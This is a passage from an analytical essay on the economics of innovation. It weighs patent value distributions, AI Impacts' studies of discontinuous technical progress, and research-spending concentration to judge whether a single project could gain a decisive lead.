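These are correlations, and fast-growing companies may patent more. Kogan and colleagues found larger but much less precise effects when they used differences between states in research tax credits, which companies don't control. *Patents, Firm Rents, and Worker Compensation* (Alam and Diegmann, 2026) provides better evidence on cause and effect from Germany, where patent applications go to examiners more or less by chance, so otherwise similar companies can be compared. Obtaining a patent made a company less likely to close and raised its productivity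 and wages.

An unusually inventive year raises a company's output, on average, by less than 1% a year over the following five years. That is far from a company outgrowing its industry, though an average over thousands of companies would hide a single case.

### The dispute over the tail

Scherer, Harhoff and their co-authors generally found that a lognormal distribution fits best. On the German survey data, it fitted better than a Pareto distribution and a more flexible three-parameter curve. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had reached the same conclusion for university licences, drugs and start-ups. On logarithmic axes the data bend downwards, as a lognormal does.

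Yet Scherer and colleagues' tail indices for the most valuable items, in the last column of their table, are mostly below 1, which implies an infinite mean. These estimates deserve some caution because the researchers fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots, a method that gave Newman a wrong answer on artificial data, and they fitted some of the lines to only 13 or 17 items.

Silverberg and Verspagen applied the more reliable Hill estimator, with a cut-off chosen from the data, to American and European patent citations, Trajtenberg's CT scanner patents and Harvard's licence income. Dutch and British surveys of patent value give only ranges, so for these they used a related method for grouped data. They estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for money returns and 3 to 5 for citations, and judged the tails fatter than a lognormal's.

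The tail index is 0.7 for patent values and 3–5 for citations, a gap too wide for citations to measure value at the top. If a patent's value rose as its citations to the power *b*, the tail index of values would equal that of citations divided by *b*, so *b* would have to be between about 4 and 7. In Kogan and colleagues' data *b* is at most 0.17, which means a patent with twice as many citations is worth at most about 13% more. Their method probably understates *b*, but hardly by a factor of 25. A later patent can cite an earlier one only once, however much money depends on it, which limits how many citations the most valuable patents can receive. The low concentration of citations is therefore weak evidence for Hanson's view that innovation is not lumpy.

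The largest patent's share of total value depends heavily on the tail assumed for the distribution. Among 1.8 million patents, a lognormal with the σ of Kogan and colleagues' estimates gives the largest patent 0.03% of the total. A lognormal skewed enough to match the German survey, where the top 10% of patents held 88% of the value, has a σ of about 2.46 and gives the largest about 0.4%. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.7 and no upper limit gives it 30% or more on average.

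Estimates of the tail may disagree partly because the tail grows heavier over time. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 listed technology companies, including Microsoft, and found that most share prices moved almost at random from month to month. Such random growth produces a lognormal distribution whose σ rises with time. The tail index of the top 13 companies accordingly fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995, which took the mean from finite to apparently infinite. A tail index below 1 may therefore reflect how long the rewards have had to diverge, and need not be a lasting property of innovation.

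Chance after the invention explains only part of the unevenness, because some problems are worth far more to solve than others. In 16 large companies that the economist Edwin Mansfield studied, 57% of research projects succeeded technically, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 projects with these average odds and prizes of equal size, and the top 10% earned only 24% of the profits. The simulations matched the real data only when the prizes were unequal from the start.

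### Inventions built on the web and mobile phones

Patents are a poor guide to new services, which companies often don't patent. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, studied what businesses built on the web and the mobile phone, patented or not. They separated incremental inventions from novel ones. An incremental invention, such as a shop's app for its existing customers, has a low cost and a predictable return. A novel invention creates a new kind of service or changes who leads a market, and most attempts fail. Netflix needed more than seven years to make streaming work reliably at scale.

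If every business in an industry made only incremental changes, their online success should be proportional to their size before the web. Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025) describes a test of this that compared the number of listeners more than 2,000 American radio stations had in 1993 with their online audiences in 2013. Stations with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013, as predicted. Among about 100 newspapers, the larger ones gained more than their proportionate share.

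The researchers then estimated the returns on 2,400 leading websites and apps in 2013 and classified each as incremental or novel. Incremental inventions accounted for about 6% of the value. The sample leaves out many small businesses, but even if all of their value came from incremental inventions, the incremental share would stay below 18%. Four media and entertainment industries and retail trade accounted for 97% of the value from novel inventions.

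This study is the most awkward evidence for Hanson on the value of inventions, because small improvements were everywhere and earned little. But "novel" describes the kind of invention, not the number of steps in it. Google's search engine and advertising network count as novel, yet by 2013 their value included years of small improvements by thousands of engineers. Google also bought YouTube after failing to build something similar. The study shows that a few services earned most of the money, but not how many separate insights each one took. Web media and retail may also favour a few winners more than most industries do, since people tend to join services that others already use.

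### Is most of the value in small innovations?

Whether Hanson is right that most of the value lies in many small innovations depends on what "small" means. If it means the least valuable 90% of patents, nearly all the evidence is against him. In the eight datasets, the bottom 90% of items held between 7% and 52% of the returns, and they held more than half only among the drugs of 1980–84 and Pakes's German patents.

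Kogan and colleagues' estimates strongly support him if "small" means small compared with the total. On the fitted lognormal, half of the value is spread across the top 6% of patents, or about 114,000. To capture a tenth of the total, a project would need thousands of the best ones. Even a breakthrough that combined a hundred patents would fall well short, because the top hundred hold only 1% of the value. This conclusion depends on the lognormal tail, and an uncapped tail with an exponent of 0.7 would reverse it.

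Patent value is more concentrated across companies than across individual patents. In an average year, the largest fifth of listed companies received 98% of all patent value by Kogan and colleagues' measure, and 76% of all patents weighted by citations. The first figure is partly circular, because their method assigns higher values to large companies' patents, but the second is not. Degner and Streb, in *Experience Matters!*, found that a few German firms held more than half of the valuable patents granted to German firms between 1877 and 1932, and that a firm's past success at innovation strongly predicted its later success. A leading firm can thus collect many modest advances. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this route, which the size of single inventions cannot rule out.

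Counting inventions that nobody patents could change the balance. Of the 15,787 listed companies that Kogan and colleagues followed from 1950 to 2010, only 5,801 filed a patent. In pharmaceuticals and medical equipment, a company's patents were typically worth about 9% of its assets per year, compared with about 0.1% in retail and 0.03% in restaurants. If the unpatented inventions are all small, they could make Hanson right in the stricter sense even if they are worth less in total than the patented ones. Where the top 10% of patents hold 60% of patent value, small unpatented improvements worth a fifth of all patents would make small innovations worth as much as large ones. Where the top 10% hold 88%, as in the German survey, the unpatented improvements would have to be worth about three quarters of all patents.

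Some unpatented innovations are large, though. Retail hardly patents, yet it was one of the five industries that held nearly all the value of novel services on the web. None of these studies measures the value of the small changes that workers and managers make to a factory, a warehouse or a piece of software without selling them separately. Kogan and colleagues estimated that patented innovation can account for 5% to 23% of the net growth of listed companies. Much of the rest comes from hiring and investment, and unpatented improvements can account for at most what is left.

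## Sudden jumps and small steps in technical performance

The value of inventions does not show whether technology moves in leaps, because a patent on a minor improvement can earn a fortune and a record-breaking machine can lose money. Finding out requires tracking a measure of performance over many years, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing or the labour a refinery needs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept extending until 2020, collected 38 such trends to see how often progress jumps.

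### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers first choose a metric. For the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, they used the pounds of cotton that one person could clean in a day. They then look at the record up to the new result and decide whether it follows a straight line or grows by a steady percentage. They work out how long progress at the average rate over that stretch would have taken to reach the new result, and subtract the years that actually passed.

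Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new model now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five years, so the new model arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity of 95 years.

The unit measures how surprising a result was, which can differ greatly from how much it improved performance. A hundred years of progress multiplies performance by 2.7 at 1% a year and by almost 14,000 at 10% a year.

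The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to project past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage, it came about 400 years early. But warships of the period seem to have grown at an accelerating rate, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with a well-established trend, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Jumps that did are called robust.

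### How much progress came in jumps

The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. These came from 63 events, since one event can break several records. Most occurred in trends too sparse or irregular for a jump to mean much. Only 20 jumps were robust, and 14 of them were of at least a century. Those 14 came from ten events.

On average, large robust jumps supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend. This supports Hanson's remark about locomotives, that the largest jumps make up a small part of the whole improvement. But 26 of the 38 trends had no large robust jump, and in the other 12, such jumps supplied 38% of the progress.

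Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It asked for examples on social media, offered a bounty for them and searched image results for abrupt-looking graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions, and the researchers pursued those with usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a rough upper bound, partly because some of the trends cover short periods and may have had jumps outside them.

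### Why the largest jumps were so large

The biggest robust jump was in explosives. Over about a thousand years, the energy in a kilogram of explosive rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. At the earlier rate, the eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* used fuller data and put the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress. Other ways of fitting the trend gave more than 3,000. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so gradual improvements to chemical explosives could not have closed the gap.

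Until 1858, a message between London and New York had to go by ship, which took over a week. An Atlantic telegraph cable completed that year carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a jump of 2,085 years. The message's length matters because, at the pace of the Queen's message, anything above about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

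That cable failed within weeks. One engineer had raised the voltage to strengthen its weak signals, which blew out the insulation after 400 messages, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). AI Impacts counted the next working cable, in 1866, as a further jump of 1,335 years. It generally keeps the old rate of progress after one jump and adopts a faster one only after two in a row, which probably made the second jump look bigger.

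The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, produced a jump in crossing speed for a different reason. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a converted bomber, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record liner crossing of 1909, but it lacked the range to cross the ocean. Aeroplanes grew faster over the next 16 years, but this progress did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so.

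Long-range missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must reach about 7,000 knots before it starts coasting. The first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, and anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

A big jump is weaker evidence of a long lead when a record includes only results that pass a threshold. In 1919, several teams were preparing to fly across the Atlantic for a newspaper's cash prize. A team whose aeroplane could fly 1,500 miles would have been left out of the record, although it needed only a small improvement to match the winner.

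### Great advances that left a smooth curve

Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis after 1943, but deaths from syphilis in the United States show no sudden drop. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found that the sharpest departure from the trend equaled only five years of progress at the previous rate, and that it came around 1940, before American factories were making the drug.

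The older syphilis treatment, based on arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of patients who completed it, slightly better than early results with penicillin. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course, which implies a cure rate of about 23% among all patients. Penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could finish it, and about 85% recovered, so a patient's chance of a cure was nearly four times as high. This comparison is rough because the cure rates come from different studies, but it suggests that the main gain came from more patients completing treatment. National death rates changed over years as doctors adopted the drug.

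Telecommunications also improved enormously without a clear jump. Engineers often rate a line by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance it can carry them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found that optical fibre was 27 years ahead of the trend if this product had been growing by a steady percentage. A rising growth rate fits the data since 1840 better, and on that assumption the jump disappears. The data also omit the better copper cables and the poorer early fibres. With those included, fibre was probably no more than twice as good as the best copper, or about six years ahead. Capacity across the Atlantic also had no ten-year jump between 1956 and 2018. AI Impacts has since noted errors in this case study but expects its conclusion to stand. It also found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs or in a well-known image-recognition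 contest.

### What the choice of metric decides

Nuclear weapons look much less revolutionary when judged by cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600 for the same energy. Each additional bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime programme over the first nine bombs raises this to $111,000. The prices for the older explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, which makes them look cheaper by comparison. Even so, the first nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in cost per unit of energy. Nuclear weapons later became much cheaper, and an American plan of 2013 worked out at very roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

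AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. Of 16 metrics for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a jump of ten years or more. Of six that approximated the product's whole purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, only two did. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and find many small ones, so those metrics rise steadily, while a neglected metric can leap when somebody pays attention to it. Six metrics are too few to settle the matter, but the Atlantic crossing fits the pattern, since liners competed for a speed title and their records rose in small steps.

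If any metric is allowed, the claim that progress is smooth could also become impossible to refute, because almost anything is smooth by some measure. The metric has to suit the question. For an air force in 1945, energy per kilogram mattered more than cost per ton, because one aircraft with an atomic bomb could carry as much explosive energy as about 4,500 aircraft each carrying the same weight of TNT. For a project meant to outgrow the economy, cost matters more, because it determines how much the project can sell and how much its customers gain.

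### What small improvements added up to

Studies of factory costs show how much a technology can improve between jumps. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, examined cracking, the splitting of heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that make good petrol. Refiners adopted nine new cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. For four of them, Enos estimated the inputs needed to produce the fuel for a fixed amount of transport, both when the first commercial plant opened and after years of improvement to the process. The table shows the change at each stage.

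| Stage | Labour | Fuel | Raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the Burton process, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% |
| Switching to the Tube and Tank process, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% |
| Switching to the Houdry process, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% |
| Switching to fluid catalytic cracking, 1942 | −83% | +128% | −26% |
| Improving fluid catalytic cracking, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% |

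Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold over the whole period. Multiplying the stages together shows that improvements to existing processes cut it 34-fold, while the three switches to new processes cut it only fourfold. Raw material use fell to about a quarter, and almost all of that saving came from improvements. If anything, these figures understate the contribution of improvements, because Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process and any savings from them are counted towards the switch that followed.

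Each new process also made further improvements possible. The Tube and Tank process ran continuously, whereas refiners had to shut down a Burton plant every day or so for cleaning. Fluid catalytic cracking kept its catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction, in a bed of powder that behaves like a liquid. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable than its competitors in 1942, and its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of them equal to the original idea. The small steps produced most of the measurable gains, but they built on that idea.

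Enos argued that imitators often contribute as much to improving a technology as the firm that introduced it. After Eugene Houdry's process succeeded, a group of oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to invent a way around his patents, and developed fluid catalytic cracking in about six years.

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) covers a second case, textiles, using thirty years of detailed cost records from several Du Pont plants that made rayon, an artificial silk. Hollander estimated separately how much the plants gained from various kinds of technical change and from economies of scale, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the increase in productivity. Both studies followed products that already had a market, and Enos chose only processes that succeeded, so they are good evidence about how an established industry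 becomes efficient but weaker evidence about inventions that create a new industry.

### Jumps that start a faster climb

When the pace of small steps changes sharply, a jump often happens at the same time. AI Impacts found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The researchers describe this as a quick observation that needs checking. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts, meaning that it carries electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After new ceramic materials appeared in 1986 and 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Air speed records had climbed by 16 miles an hour each year until a British jet broke the trend in 1956, and then climbed by 129 miles an hour each year.

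If the pattern is real, the first jump may matter less than the improvements that follow it. To gain a long lead in the way Yudkowsky describes, one project would have to keep all of those improvements to itself. In superconductors, the improvements came from a rapid series of discoveries in similar materials. In oil refining, competitors were also making improvements within a few years.

### Changing a record or changing an economy

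The ten events with large robust jumps had very different consequences.

| Event | Metric | Jump (years) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids within about a century, then no taller building for nearly 4,000 years |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Years of losses, then work laying the 1866 cable |
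| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failure within weeks |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting link between markets |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Shelling too inaccurate for any target smaller than a city |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Mass air travel from 1945 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | The world's busiest road bridge |
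| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | No clear early saving in cost |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from 14 hours |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | Superconductors about 35 degrees warmer within a year |

The 1866 telegraph is the only strong candidate for having changed an economy almost at once. Its predecessor made the larger jump but changed very little, because it was slow and soon broke. The difference was reliability, which the speed metric does not measure.

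Mass air travel across the Atlantic began about a generation after the 1919 flight. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates its start to a 1945 flight with 12 passengers, and 312,000 people crossed by air in 1950. Steamships had improved gradually on the same route. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* describes how technical improvements cut the crossing from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. Liner services began to close only in the 1950s.

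Delays start before the first sale. Enos compared 35 well-known inventions, from the safety razor to xerography, and found that an average of 13.6 years passed between the idea and its first commercial use. The interval was one year for Freon refrigerants and 79 years for the fluorescent lamp. A project with a breakthrough would have to greatly shorten this interval to outgrow everyone else before they could respond.

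Weapons are an exception to the economic test. The missile of 1957 added nothing to anyone's output, but it cut the time a government had to react to an attack from hours to minutes. Such a jump bears on the strongest sense of dominance, the power to overrule others, where a single metric can matter more than cost or sales.

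## How research spending is spread and what the best idea adds

Research produces both large advances and small improvements, so a project's chance of making the next large advance depends partly on its share of the world's research. That chance also depends on how the number of attempts affects the quality of the best result.

### Who pays for research

The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* uses published accounts to rank the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research and development (R&D). These companies fund over 90% of business-funded R&D worldwide. In 2024 they spent €1,446.2 billion, of which software companies accounted for 24.9%, makers of computer and communications hardware for 22.0%, health companies for 19.9% and car makers for 13.6%.

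Amazon ranked first in R&D spending with €65.3 billion, or 4.5% of the total, according to Topyıldız's Turkish summary of the ranking, *2025 AB Endüstriyel AR-GE Yatırım Puan Tablosu*. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple came next. Science|Business reports that the five companies together account for around 15% of the total, twice their share a decade earlier. Software's share has also nearly doubled since 2015, when it was 13%.

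*The 2024 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Napolitano and colleagues, 2024) puts the top 50 companies' share of the research spending it covers at 40.1% in 2023, and the top ten's at 18.4%. It leaves out Amazon, whose accounts combine research with spending on infrastructure. Applying the average research intensity of software companies to Amazon's sales gives an estimate of €50.7 billion, and using the intensities of Alibaba and Alphabet gives a range of €39.6 billion to €74.8 billion. Including the €50.7 billion would raise the top 50's share to about 42%.

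For a Pareto distribution, these shares correspond to a tail index α of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Research spending is therefore less concentrated than patent earnings, whose α is about 0.7.

Governments and universities pay for research too. OECD (2026) estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion in 2024, so Amazon's share was a little under 2%. This share is rough because the OECD adjusts for price differences between countries and the company ranking does not. The United States and China each spent about $1 trillion, or a little over a quarter of the total.

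The United States accounted for 69% of the world's research spending in 1960, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*. Japan's economy still grew more than twice as fast as America's during the 1960s, largely by adopting technology that others had developed.

### The best of many attempts

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) connects random discoveries to steady growth. In his model, each piece of research yields a new production technique, whose productivity is a random draw from a distribution with a Pareto tail. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so productivity depends on the largest draw rather than the sum of all draws.

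The best of *N* draws from such a tail grows as *N*^(1/α), so doubling cumulative research multiplies the best technique's productivity by 2^(1/α), a gain of 26% at α = 3. The gain is the same whether research goes from a thousand attempts to two thousand or from a million to two million. Steady productivity growth therefore requires cumulative research to grow exponentially. If cumulative research grows by 4% a year and α is 3, productivity grows by about 1.3% a year.

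Most attempts add nothing because they don't beat the best idea so far. The hundredth attempt has a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far, and the millionth has a one in a million chance. Adding up these chances gives only about 14 record-breaking ideas among the first million attempts. Kortum used this to explain why the number of American patents stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply.

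The model also implies that the chance that a new best technique is at least *k* times as productive as the old one is *k*^(−α), no matter how advanced the technology already is.

| Tail index α | Gain from doubling cumulative research | Chance that a new best technique at least doubles the old one's productivity | Chance that it is at least ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 169% | 62% | 20% |
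| 1.5 | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15% | 3% | 0.001% |

The α in this table describes how productive techniques are. An estimate from patent earnings cannot simply replace it, because earnings also depend on market size and on how well the patent keeps rivals out.

### New ideas from old ones

In Kortum's model, researchers make each draw from scratch. Martin Weitzman proposed in 1998 that researchers instead combine existing ideas, as Thomas Edison did when he tried thousands of materials as filaments for his light bulb. A successful combination can then be used in new ones. Once the light bulb existed, for example, someone could put it in a desk lamp or a headlight.

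The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a worked example of such a model. A hundred ideas make 4,950 different pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas, rounding down. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 60 more ideas. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but there are about 1.6 million untested pairs in the sixth round and about 153 million in the seventh.

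By then researchers can no longer afford to test everything. If each test costs $1 million, all US output in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. From that point, progress is limited by the money available for research rather than the number of possible ideas. As long as the share of useful pairs stays constant, the economy settles into steady exponential growth.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, derived steady growth in a different way in a 2021 paper. He assumed that combinations differ in quality and that the distribution of quality has a much thinner tail than Kortum's. Very good combinations are then extremely rare, so finding a better one soon becomes very hard. If quality follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about six tries on average to beat a quality of 1 and more than three million to beat a quality of 5.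 However, the number of possible combinations also grows extremely fast.

If the quality of combinations has an average of 1 and a tail that falls off exponentially, the best of *N* combinations has a quality of roughly ln *N*. Ten ingredients, each either used or left out, can make 2^10 combinations, or about a thousand, and the best has a quality of about 7. Twenty ingredients make about a million combinations, and the best has a quality of about 14. The quality of the best combination is roughly proportional to the number of ingredients, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, that quality also grows by about 2% a year.

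Jones assumes that researchers can sort through the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. This assumption gets harder to believe as ingredients accumulate, since 266 ingredients allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a model in which researchers gradually lose the ability to sort, and progress slows. They thought AI could postpone this but not prevent it.

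The two theories of steady growth imply very different jumps. With Kortum's Pareto tail, a tenfold improvement is as likely late in a technology's history as early on. With Jones's exponential tail, each new best combination beats the last by 1 unit of quality on average, which is 14% when the best is 7 and 7% when it is 14, so improvements become more frequent but proportionally smaller. Both theories fit a century of steady growth, so that record does not show whether a very large jump is still possible.

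### More researchers for the same progress

Kortum's and Jones's models both require ever more research effort, and that effort has grown. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

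The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year and halved every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Research productivity also fell in medicine and in work to raise crop yields.

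The chip figures fit Kortum's model badly. Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count, which would require an α of about 0.2. Advances would then be rare and enormous, and half of them would multiply the transistor count by at least 32. Chips actually improved in small, regular steps, because engineers started each design from the previous one. Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of metric, because a chip with a thousand times as many transistors is not a thousand times as useful. Even so, chips are a strong example for Hanson's side, because a great many researchers produced very fast progress over four decades without one dominant leap.

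The economy-wide decline is more doubtful. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three of critics' objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or research may have become less disruptive without becoming less efficient. The measurement problem is serious because Bloom and his co-authors counted ideas for the whole economy using total factor productivity, which also changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as how fully factories are running. A critique cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) argues that economists should never use it to measure innovation.

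Research is also difficult to count. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) attributes the apparent decline in drug research productivity to earlier studies that counted other kinds of medical research as clinical trials. Such research has roughly doubled since 2010, so including it made drug companies appear to get less from each trial. This correction applies only to the drug industry and doesn't change the chip figures.

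### Would half the research find half the advances?

Suppose a project does half of all the research in a field and everyone else pools the other half. In Kortum's model, every attempt has the same chance of being the best, so the project finds half of the record-breaking techniques on average and has an even chance of holding the best technique at any time. If both sides keep their techniques secret, the chance that the project's best is at least twice as productive as its rivals' is 1/(1 + 2^α), or 11% at α = 3 and 26% at α = 1.5. The chance of a tenfold lead is 0.1% at α = 3 and 3% at α = 1.5.

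Secrecy holds back innovation more when new ideas come from combining existing ones. If two groups each have 100 different ideas and keep them secret, each group can try 4,950 pairs. If they share, they can try 19,900, including 10,000 that combine one idea from each group. But if one group hides its ideas while the other publishes, the secretive group can try all 19,900 pairs, about four times as many as its rival. A project therefore gains most from secrecy while other researchers keep publishing.

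Returns to scale describe how much research output rises when spending rises. Zvi Griliches reviewed the evidence for companies in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990). Among larger companies, those that spend twice as much on research have nearly twice as many patents. But when a given company raises its own spending by 10%, its patents rise by only about 3% to 6%.

If patents rose in proportion to spending, a project with half the world's research spending would get half the patents. If they rose only with the square root of spending, and ten rivals each spent 5% of the total, the project would get about 24%. That is probably too low, because a large project could divide itself into ten separate laboratories, and because year-to-year changes in one company's budget may take a long time to show up in its patents.

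Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper, in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996), tried to explain why large companies get fewer patents and innovations per dollar of research than small ones. Suppose an improvement costs €50,000 to develop and saves one cent per item. A company that makes a million items would save only €10,000, so the improvement isn't worth developing. A company that makes ten million would save €100,000, so it is. Large companies therefore pursue weaker ideas that small companies sensibly ignore, and their lower output per dollar doesn't prove that they do research badly. A big project may even have an advantage, because it can profit from improvements that no small rival would attempt.

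Coordination may help too. If ten companies each test the same hundred materials, they run a thousand tests and learn the results of a hundred. One project could test a thousand different materials for the same money. But ten companies that disagreed about what would work might test different materials, and a single management could rule out the best material for everyone.

Researchers' knowledge also limits how widely a project can spread its effort. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "burden of knowledge" to mean that as knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller part of it. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he describes a study in *Nature* by Hill and colleagues, which found that the farther researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new papers and patents were to have a large impact. The drop was steeper in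 the 2010s than in the 1970s. A project that did half the research on batteries could not easily redirect its staff to do half the research on vaccines.

Jones also emphasises that research consists of tasks that depend on one another. If a drug company spends half its time designing molecules and half testing them, designing them instantly would only double its speed. So a project with an enormous advantage in one task may have only a modest advantage overall, unless it can also speed up the others.

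A project with half the research in one field could therefore plausibly find about half the advances there, and perhaps more if it read its rivals' work and kept its own secret. No company does close to half of the world's research across all fields. Amazon, with 4.5% of corporate research, would need more than 20 times its current research budget to match all the other companies on the list combined.

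### Luck in a large portfolio

Chance could still give a small project a large share of the value. A company needs about 230 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one idea in the top 1%. Scherer and Harhoff likewise argue that a funder must often support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success.

Luck affects the return on even a large research portfolio, and the size of the effect depends on the tail of the distribution of idea values. Suppose a project makes a share *p* of all attempts, and each idea's value is an independent draw from a Pareto distribution with α below 1. The project's average share of the total value is *p*. With many ideas, the standard deviation of its share approaches the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − α). At α = 0.7, a project with half the attempts would get 50% of the value on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage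 points. This would not fall if the project and its competitors all made ten times as many attempts. At α = 1.5, with a million ideas, the same project's standard deviation is only about one percentage point.

At α = 0.7, a company with 4.5% of the attempts would get a share of the total value with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. It would usually get very little and occasionally get a large part of the total. The real spread must be somewhat smaller, since no idea can be worth more than the economy can pay. But a heavy tail makes the winner harder to predict as well as richer. A project that did half the world's research would still miss the most valuable idea half the time.

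## How long a leader stays ahead and how much of the gain it keeps

To dominate an economy, a project that finds the best idea in its field has to stay ahead of its followers long enough to use it, and keep enough of the gain to outgrow its customers. Evidence on both points comes from ordinary companies, many of which are far more productive than rivals that make similar things.

### The gap between the best and the rest

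Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared the total factor productivity of American factories within narrowly defined industries. On average, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), a newer official series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers 86 industries and compares factories at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The factory at the 75th percentile was 1.59 times as productive in 1987 and 1.70 times in 2021. When larger factories are given more weight, the ratio rose only from 1.58 to 1.63.

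Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found wider gaps between factories in poorer countries. They measured revenue per unit of input, and a factory at the 90th percentile earned 5.0 times as much as one at the 10th in India in 1994, and 4.9 times as much in China in 2005. Their method gave a ratio of 3.3 for the United States, well above Syverson's figure, so the comparison between countries is more informative than any single number.

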